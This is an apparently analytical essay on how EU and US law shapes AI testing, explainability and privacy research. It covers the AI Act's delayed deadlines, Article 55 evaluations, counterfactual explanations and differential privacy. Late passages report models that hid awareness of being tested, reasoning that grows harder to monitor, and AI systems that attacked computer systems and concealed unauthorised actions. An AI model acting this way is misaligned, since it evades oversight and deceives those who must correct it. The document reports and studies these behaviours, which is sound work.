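Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and changed when they apply. The dates below come from the original Act and from Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
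|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the change. Together these had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

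The Omnibus also reduces the number of systems that will need tests under the Act. It moves machinery to a list of products that most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to directly. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where other product laws already give equal protection, so it can limit the AI Act's requirements for those products.

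The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before its deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch a CV sorter in November 2027, leave the design largely unchanged, and sell it for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Does the delay help or harm measurement?

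The delay weakens firms' demand for tests. A company that must declare its software's accuracy next month will pay for a test now, but one with a year left can wait, and it may expect another postponement if legislators have already moved the deadline once. The delay also leaves researchers without the documents, complaints and disputes that enforcement would produce. In New York, researchers could show what was wrong with the audits of hiring software only because some employers had published them.

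Supporters of delay reply that a deadline without usable standards would have produced poor tests or none. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* asked for 24 more months because the standards were developing too slowly to be usable in time. Bitkom represents German technology companies, which save money when duties start later. But the Orange Book gives the argument some support, because it fixed a definition of computer security too early. The shortened procedure at CEN and CENELEC carries a similar risk, because a standard can take legal effect with known criticisms left for the next edition to address.

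Extra time will improve measurement only if somebody uses it to develop tests. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, and three years later it had one for management systems. Bitkom also wants the standards to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible. That would make them easier to follow, but it would make companies' existing tests the official ones.

The delay probably does least harm to accuracy testing, which firms have commercial reasons to do anyway. It is likely to do more harm to tests that need years of research, because firms have little reason to fund that work unless they expect the law to require the test. Enforcement could also remain weak after the new dates, since national authorities will supervise many of the high-risk systems. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that "most member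 states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

### What a "state of the art" clause can do

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

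One objection is that such a clause makes the law follow research, because it does not oblige anyone to invent better tests. If nobody knows how to test whether a model would evade human oversight, a provider can run a crude test, or perhaps none, and still claim to have matched the best available practice. Developers also do much of the research on evaluation, so their own practices help to define the state of the art against which the AI Office judges them.

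The testing duty grows as research advances. Once a university group has published a clearly better test, a provider that keeps using the old one may no longer comply, even if the Act hasn't changed. A researcher who develops a good test therefore has a chance of seeing every leading developer run it, whereas the Orange Book offered researchers no similar chance.

The objection seems right about the first test of a property, since Article 55 cannot create a test where none exists. But the reply seems right about later tests. Article 55 can spread a better test that would otherwise have stayed in a journal, provided an authority is able to recognise that test and willing to insist on it.

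The wording makes this harder, because tests are rarely standardised when they are new and may be out of date once they are. A provider could defend an old benchmark as the standard protocol, while the AI Office pointed to a newer one as the state of the art. For high-risk systems, a weaker version of the clause in Article 8 requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, so a new test of explanations would first have to gain general acceptance.

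Turning the Act into tests also involves choices that better science cannot settle. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces definitions that providers largely set. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as a success in a test of the model's abilities, because it assumed the model could have done the task.

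The way testers count refusals can change a score greatly. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% (30 out of 50) if they are left out. OpenAI's choice is cautious because, if wrong, it overstates the danger, and Martino Lena accepts that it is defensible. But if another provider chose differently, the two companies' results would not be comparable. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements and require providers to disclose each judgement.

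Researchers have started to organise existing tests around the Code. The index by Emmerson and colleagues summarises its results as letter grades, which range from B+ to F+ in the dashboard's overview. These grades might help the AI Office decide which providers to question, but neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a minimum grade. Prandi and colleagues found almost no questions on loss of control in popular benchmarks and concluded that public benchmarks alone could not provide the evidence the Code requires.

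### What evidence does the AI Office ask for?

Most of the evidence comes from the providers. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results, how they looked for the model's limitations, and any adversarial testing. They may use public tests or their own. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2025 the AI Office has discussed their risk assessments with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and may use formal powers when they are not enough.

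Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm is the legal representative of model providers, so the account is close to the events but gives the providers' side. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that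 the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

An information request can show whether a company tested its model and how it interpreted the results, but the company still chooses the test, at least at first. Providers that do not answer or that give misleading answers face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the information is insufficient, or the Office's scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model directly.

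*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such a test would work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so the provider cannot record what the evaluators do or train its next model on their questions.

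Neither this regulation nor Article 55 names a benchmark or a minimum score. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* reports that some of the Office's officials and independent experts wrote that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without burdening developers excessively.

### Rules for the evaluators

The AI Office has made more visible progress on who should test models than on which tests to use. On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should understand the risk being tested, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The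 Office warns that its views may change as the field develops.

This addresses a weakness that was obvious in the New York hiring audits, where a company that pays for its own audit can choose an undemanding auditor. But a qualified, independent evaluator can still use a poor test.

A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its models, staff and documents much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, asks what evaluators should be able to see (such as training data and incident records), how long they should stay, what they may publish, and when a company may black out part of a report.

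The call shows how the Office learns what the state of the art is. The Office invites proposals from people who have carried out or written about embedded evaluations, and cites the research groups Apollo Research and GovAI as examples. It will combine the proposals into one document for discussion at the workshop. The law is following research here, as critics of Article 55 predicted. But the Office could come to expect every large developer to use a method that a few groups proposed, which is how defenders of the clause say it should work.

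The Office has been adding experts for this work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, whose tasks include model testing and evaluation. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet. In July the European Commission (2026) was recruiting technology specialists for the teams that supervise and enforce the Act. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office but no figure.

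### What public money pays for

The clearest example of EU spending on tests is a €9.08 million tender that the AI Office announced in 2025. Five of its six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software and computing support to test AI agents on complex tasks.

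For each risk, the contractors must work out how harm could occur and set thresholds for concern, then build tests and fit existing public ones into the same scheme. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice also mentions uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A group led by the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI will work with the Office for three years, alongside the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others. If the other contracts last as long, the whole tender would cost about €3 million a year.

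The Joint Research Centre has concentrated on similar subjects. In October 2025 it released six outside studies on the computing power, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), deals directly with benchmarks.

The EU has spent less on a permanent testing body. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* had a budget of €1.5 million. DATUREX's *Art. 84 AI Act* page explains that Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing support structures that can give authorities independent technical advice. With enough data and staff, such a body could eventually resemble NIST.

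Research programmes are far larger but have other aims. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reports two calls worth €307.3 million under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Of this, €221.8 million is for "trustworthy" AI services, data services and European strategic autonomy. The projects include robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. Some may also develop tests, but the total is not a budget for evaluation.

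The tender and the pilot total €10.58 million, about 3% of the amount in those two calls. The tender does not name explainability, privacy or copyright among its risks, although the sociotechnical lot could include some work on privacy. The AI Office is paying for tests of the dangers listed in the Code of Practice, so researchers who work on those dangers now have a buyer for their tests as well as a legal argument for developing them.

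The Commission will keep much of what the Office buys private. That keeps the questions out of training data, but outside researchers will not be able to study the tests or try to improve on a published score. Developers can still compete on secret tests, as they did on NIST's face recognition tests, but only if they can enter a system and see how it compares with the rest.

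## Did the GDPR create explainability research, and will the Act give it tests?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is the closest precedent for what the AI Act might do. The European Parliament adopted it in April 2016, and within months researchers were arguing about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Research on explainability grew quickly in the same years.

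### A right that was hard to find in the text

*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) argued that the GDPR would effectively let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Articles 13 and 14 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies faced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so they had good reason to find out what that phrase meant.

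The GDPR does not define an adequate explanation. Goodman and Flaxman proposed that an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its prediction, so that people could tell, for example, whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. Showing this is easy for a simple linear model and very hard for a neural network. They saw the law as an opportunity for computer scientists to lead the design of explainable algorithms and "evaluation frameworks", so they expected better measurement as well as more research.

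Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the GDPR contains no such right. It mentions obtaining an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had included the right, and legislators seem to have dropped it on purpose. Wachter and her colleagues argued that a bank had to tell applicants how its scoring system works in general, which it can do before it scores anyone, but did not have to tell a rejected applicant why she in particular had failed. They called this weaker entitlement a "right to be informed".

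Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, took a position between the two. They agreed that no single provision creates the right, but argued that the articles on meaningful information are binding and so the right is not "illusory".

### How the dispute produced a method

Wachter and Mittelstadt then joined Chris Russell of the University of Surrey to propose a kind of explanation that would avoid the legal and technical obstacles. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggested telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. A bank could tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000. This does not require her to understand the model or the bank to reveal it.

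Many such statements may be true of one decision, so the method looks for the smallest change. It adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input usually varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here *x* is the real application, *x'* is the altered one, and *k* indexes the inputs. MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of input *k*. For income, this is the median of the absolute differences between each applicant's income and the median income.

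Suppose a lender subtracts twice an applicant's debts from her income and approves the loan if the result is at least £25,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores £10,000 and fails. She would pass with an income of £45,000, or with debts of £2,500. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, the change in income has a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5 and the change in debt 7,500/3,000 = 2.5. The method would give her the explanation about income because its distance is smaller.

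She might find it much easier to pay off £7,500 than to earn another £15,000 a year. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for how easily the person could act on them.

For a more complex model, a computer searches for the altered application by minimising

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where *f(x')* is the model's output for the altered application and *y'* is the output the applicant wants. The program raises the weight *λ* until the output is close enough to *y'*. Developers train neural networks with similar searches, so the method needed no new mathematics.

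The choice of distance measure can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and asked what changes to these inputs would bring each prediction to the average. With an ordinary distance measure that ignored the inputs' different scales, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, far outside the usual range. Other explanations gave race a value such as 0.3, although the data coded it as 0 or 1. When the team restricted race to 0 or 1 and adjusted for scale, the answers became sensible. For example, one black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 would have received the average prediction if the student had been white, with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

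That result is evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race. But a counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on, so an explanation that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender could give every rejected applicant a true explanation about income even if its model also penalised them for their race.

Counterfactual explanations are the clearest example of a research method the GDPR helped create. Wachter and colleagues designed them around the legal dispute and checked them against the GDPR's provisions.

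### What the Court decided about a €10 phone contract

The legal question remained open until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her creditworthiness too low.

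The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did little to explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but CK had to go to another court to enforce the ruling. That court's expert thought she should receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

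The Court of Justice decided that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. But a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the word "counterfactual".

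The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be true of the system as well as easy to follow. The judgment gives no test for this. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority that sees the information could compare an explanation with the real formula, but it would have to decide for itself how closely they must match.

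### Was it the GDPR or DARPA?

Besides the GDPR, interest in explanations also came from DARPA, which planned a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in 2015. According to XAITK, a website about the programme, the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list questions that a user should be able to answer, such as why the system did one thing and not another, and when to trust it.

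The largest study of the field comes from researchers at CNIL, the data protection authority that enforces the GDPR in France. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) collected more than 16,000 publications and found that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016, around the time of DARPA's programme. By 2017, highly cited papers were naming the GDPR as a major reason for the work.

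DARPA fits the date slightly better, but neither explanation fits well. DARPA's teams had not started in 2016 and the GDPR did not apply until 2018, though researchers could have anticipated either one. Some of the field's main techniques are also older than both. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and listed the work that computer scientists in the field cite most. Third on the list is a 2013 method for visualising what an image classifier responds to. Goodman and Flaxman themselves wrote in 2016 that explaining neural networks was already becoming an active area of research.

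Some of the apparent growth also comes from a change of name. Berkouk and colleagues report that "explainability" gradually replaced the older word "interpretability", so researchers could be counted for the first time just by using the new word for the same work. DARPA's programme, which had "explainable" in its title, is a likely source of the new label.

Jacovi's data suggest that the GDPR played a modest role. Outside computer science, explainability research grew most sharply in 2016, when the GDPR was adopted, in 2018, when it took effect, and in 2021. But medicine grew strongly in the same three years, and doctors had their own reasons to want explanations. Computer scientists in the field directed 44% of their citations of legal scholarship to one American law review article, *Accountable Algorithms*. But Goodman and Flaxman's paper, which the database classes as mathematics, was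 the third most cited mathematics paper among mathematicians in the field. Jacovi warns that the database contains errors and favours computer science.

There is no good comparison topic for testing whether the GDPR led to more explainability research. Pialat (2024), in *A new project on explainable artificial intelligence*, names only AI fairness research as a control. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should also prevent discriminatory effects, so the law could have encouraged both fields.

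Deep learning seems to explain most of the growth in explainability research. Neural networks became much better but also much harder to understand than older methods, so soldiers, doctors, banks and legislators all faced the same problem at about the same time. The GDPR did not create the field, but it prompted one important method and gave researchers a lasting justification to cite.

### A field with many surveys and no standard

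Neither the GDPR nor DARPA gave the field an accepted test, although DARPA tried to produce one. Evaluation was one of the three technical areas in its explainable AI programme, alongside new methods and the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the teams measured whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance at a task. Unlike the word error rate in DARPA's speech programme, these measures depend on the users, the task and how the researchers present the explanation.

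Four years after the programme ended, Berkouk and colleagues found that explainability research still lacked clear definitions and standard metrics. Literature reviews made up at least five times as large a share of its papers as in comparable computer science topics. Reviews normally help a field agree on shared categories, but these used competing ones.

Berkouk and colleagues also found that nearly 60% of the 100 most cited explainability authors had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Only ten of the 100 most cited authors in AI appeared in the explainability database, and only one of those ten had helped write any of its 100 most cited papers.

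From this, Berkouk and colleagues hypothesize that explainability research works as a "shield" for the rest of AI. In their account, when regulators, journalists and users demand explanations, explainability researchers respond with a stream of new methods, which reassure people enough for the leading groups to go on building opaque models. Berkouk and colleagues do not think anyone planned this.

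The statistics fit the hypothesis, but they could also have more ordinary explanations. Deep learning had only recently become dominant when the field took off, so many experienced statisticians and computer scientists would have had no publications on it. A topic that attracts doctors and lawyers may also need more reviews than one confined to computer science, although five times as many is a large difference.

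The search terms are a bigger problem. Pialat's list of them omits "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name for attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Laboratories such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams for this, and a search that left out much of their work would understate developers' interest in explaining their models.

A count of papers and authors cannot show that anyone felt reassured. Testing the claim would require finding regulators or buyers who dropped an objection because a company had offered an explanation. CK's case is a counterexample, since Dun & Bradstreet's explanation led to years of litigation. The study has better support for its account of how the field responds to criticism from within. Berkouk and colleagues cite a theoretical result that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at identifying what influenced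 a model, and they observe that such results have had little effect on what researchers do.

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its result. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Suppose a CV sorter rejects people from certain postcodes, and a separate program explains each rejection by citing the applicant's short work experience. Recruiters might rate these explanations highly because experience is a normal reason to reject someone, even though the sorter based its rejections on postcodes.

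A test in which people rate explanations would give this program a high score. To catch it, a tester would have to change only the postcode and see whether the decision changed. That is easy with a dozen inputs but much harder with a letter of application, because the tester could change any of hundreds of words and many of the changes would produce strange text. Wachter and colleagues found a similar difficulty with images. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a completely different label, so the "closest" counterfactual may be meaningless to a human reader.

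Even a faithful explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several common types of explanation for a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help someone exercise her rights, which neither plausibility ratings nor faithfulness checks measure. The study collected only nine questionnaires and six interviews, so it shows how some legal experts reason but not how common their views are.

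### Tests for explanations of language models

Recent work on language models partly gets around the lack of a known right answer by creating situations in which the researchers know it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The two copies are trained to bring the reconstruction close to the original.

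A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a sentence about cooking stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so they checked for it separately. In one set of tests, they looked for facts about a user, such as occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried.

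In the more demanding test, researchers train a model to misbehave, and AI agents try to find out what is wrong with it. The researchers know the right answer because they created the fault. Agents with the translation tool did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the faulty model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was in a test, although its output did not mention this.

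Another kind of test uses questions with a known intermediate step. To name the main language of the country whose capital is Lisbon, a model would normally have to identify Portugal first. A tool that reads the model's internal state should therefore find "Portugal" partway through. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used such tests to compare three tools. Their new tool, the J++ lens, found the steps more reliably than the two earlier versions, mainly because it discards groups of activations that produce poor readings. The researchers ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The tests also assume that the model took the expected steps, but it may have learned a shortcut.

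These tests are real progress on faithfulness, but they would be hard to apply to a rejected job applicant. Nobody planted the reason for her rejection, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. The tools also need access to the model's internals. Marino, a computer scientist at Cambridge, pointed out in 2024 that many firms build their products on closed models they can reach only through an online service. Such a firm could not run these tests on its own CV sorter unless the model's developer helped.

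### What moves this work inside a laboratory

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks and now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities because a complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

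One reason is that people can learn less from what newer models write about their own reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company that relied on this text would miss more of what a newer model does.

A series of incidents has also created a need for explanations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then need to know why the model acted as it did, and the company has to explain this to the public.

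These reasons come from the developer's own difficulties with its models and have little to do with a customer's right to an explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on practical problems with measurable results. The two teams' decisions suggest that a laboratory will fund work on better explanations when it needs them to control a model. The Act's articles on explanations address the needs of people outside the laboratory, but its testing duties for models with systemic risk could add to the laboratory's own need.

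### Who owes an explanation under the Act?

Three articles of the Act deal with explanations, and each protects different people. The Act uses the term "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer that uses one to sort CVs.

| Article | Who has the duty | Whom it helps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions that describe, where applicable, how it can help explain that output |
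| 14 | Mainly the provider | The person overseeing the system | A design that lets this person interpret the output correctly and overrule it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Articles 13 and 14 cover all high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed them along with the other high-risk duties. Article 86 covers most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

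Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the Act does not require that software made the decision alone, so it can cover a recruiter who reads a score and then decides. But it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right to an explanation. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR has given that right for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when a human takes part.

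An employer might tell an applicant that software ranked her 212th out of 300 and that the company interviewed the top 20. This clearly describes the software's role but gives no reason for her rank. It is uncertain whether the "main elements" of a decision include that reason. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) conclude from GDPR cases that the Act's right to an explanation also leaves many legal questions unanswered.

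### Will these articles produce an accepted test?

The argument for expecting a test is that people can challenge an explanation. Disputes over searches for evidence in American lawsuits made reliable figures useful, and disputes under Article 86 could do the same for explanations. An employer that has to answer a rejected applicant needs information that only the provider has, so it would ask for explanation tools when it buys the software. Providers would then compete on these tools and need a way to show that theirs work.

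Counterfactual explanations would be a natural place to start, because the Court has in effect said they can be enough. They are also easy to check without examining the inside of the model. An inspector could take 200 rejected applications, make the change each explanation names, and run the applications through the system again. If the system accepts 188 of them, 94% of the explanations were true. A standards committee could write down this procedure, and researchers could compete to raise the score.

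A company could get 100% on this test by telling everyone that they needed an income of a million pounds. The test would therefore have to limit the size of the change, which would require an agreed way to measure it. Wachter and colleagues showed how much the explanation depends on the measure chosen, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to measure the distance between possible situations. A perfect score also wouldn't show that the system ignored race. The test could easily become like the four-fifths rule, which is convenient but inconclusive.

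For language models, even this limited test would be difficult because there is no agreed way to make a small, meaningful change to a CV. COMPL-AI had no test for explainability. Marino noted that researchers do not agree on how to define explainability, let alone evaluate it, and advised standards bodies not to set requirements that the best researchers do not yet know how to meet. This is reasonable advice, but a committee that follows it will probably ask for documents and staff training instead.

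Article 14 adds a complication because it concerns whether a person interprets the output correctly, which depends on their training and workload as well as on the system. A provider could run an experiment with users, as DARPA's teams did, but the result might not hold at another company.

The standards the Commission has requested cover Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so courts and authorities will have to work out what an explanation to an affected person must contain. They are slow to settle such questions. The Court of Justice confirmed the GDPR's right to an explanation almost nine years after Parliament adopted the law, and more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract that far, and judges don't need a benchmark because they decide one case at a time.

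An accepted test therefore seems possible for systems with a short list of inputs, such as credit scoring, where a court could ask a lender to show that its counterfactuals hold. For language models, tests of faithfulness are more likely to come from developers' efforts to monitor their own models. An employer could use those tests only if the developer gave it access, which Article 86 does not require.

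## How have privacy laws changed privacy research, and what does the Act add?

US health law, US census law and the GDPR all restrict how organisations may use or disclose information about people, and researchers cite all three as reasons for technical work. The health rules include a list of items to remove, which a programmer can work from, but the other two laws require a result that somebody else has to define.

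### A list that became a benchmark

HIPAA is a US law passed in 1996. The privacy rule issued under it, which most hospitals had to follow from April 2003, restricts the use of patient records only if they identify the patient. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, says organisations alter identifying data more for legal reasons than for technical ones.

A hospital can exempt a record from the rule in two ways. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying the patient is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, all dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state. Ages above 89 are also removed, because so few people reach them. A hospital that uses this second method must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.

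Much of a medical record is ordinary prose, where names are harder to remove than from a database column because "Parkinson" may be a patient or a disease. In 2006 i2b2, a federally funded research centre in Boston, set a shared task on this problem. The organisers took 889 hospital discharge summaries, marked the identifiers, and replaced them with invented ones so that they could share the notes. Some of the new names were also medical terms. Others appeared in no dictionary, so programs that relied on lists of names missed them.

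The task used precision and recall, the two measures from the Legal Track, and combined them into one score:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Seven teams took part. Özlem Uzuner, Yuan Luo and Peter Szolovits, who organised the task, reported in 2007 that the best systems scored above 98%. A program with 98% recall would still leave 4,000 identifiers in place if a hospital released 10,000 notes with 20 identifiers in each.

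Later rounds were harder. The 2014 task went beyond HIPAA's list, because details that are harmless in one note can identify a patient when combined with details from others. Only three of ten teams scored above 0.90. In 2016, nine teams ran their existing software unchanged on psychiatric notes, and the best scored 0.799. When teams had two months to train on similar notes, the best score was 0.914. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that software with a good published score would work on its own records.

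Research on removing identifying details from medical text began years before HIPAA's privacy rule took effect. Latanya Sweeney published a program that did this, called Scrub, in 1996. The rule later gave researchers an agreed set of categories, so annotators could mark the correct answers, and it gave hospitals a reason to want the software.

The benchmark has the same weakness as the list. It measures how completely a program removes the marked items, not whether anyone could still recognise the patient. A note about a goalkeeper who broke a leg in last year's cup final could identify the patient even if it contained no name, date or address.

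### A definition of privacy for the census

The US Census Bureau may not publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's answers. Congress wrote this rule into the current legal code in 1954. For decades the Bureau protected people with methods such as swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different places, but it couldn't say how much protection these methods gave.

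Theorists showed why that mattered. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who publishes too many accurate statistics about a dataset makes it possible to reconstruct almost all of it. Three years later Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith proposed the definition now known as differential privacy. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D'* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

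$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Whatever the agency publishes would have been almost as likely if you had not answered. The parameter *ε* limits how much the chance can differ, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. With *ε* = 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance without your record has a chance of between about 9% and 11% with it. With *ε* = 1, the chance can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, and with *ε* = 10, by a factor of up to about 22,000.

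An agency achieves this by adding random noise. One person can change a simple count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, drawn from a suitable distribution, is enough. Suppose a block has 12 residents over 65. At *ε* = 1 the published figure will be wrong by 1 on average, so it might be 11 or 13. At *ε* = 0.1 the average error is 10, which makes the figure useless. Privacy losses also add up across tables. Two tables that each use *ε* = 0.5 together use 1, so the agency has to set a total budget and divide it among everything it wants to publish.

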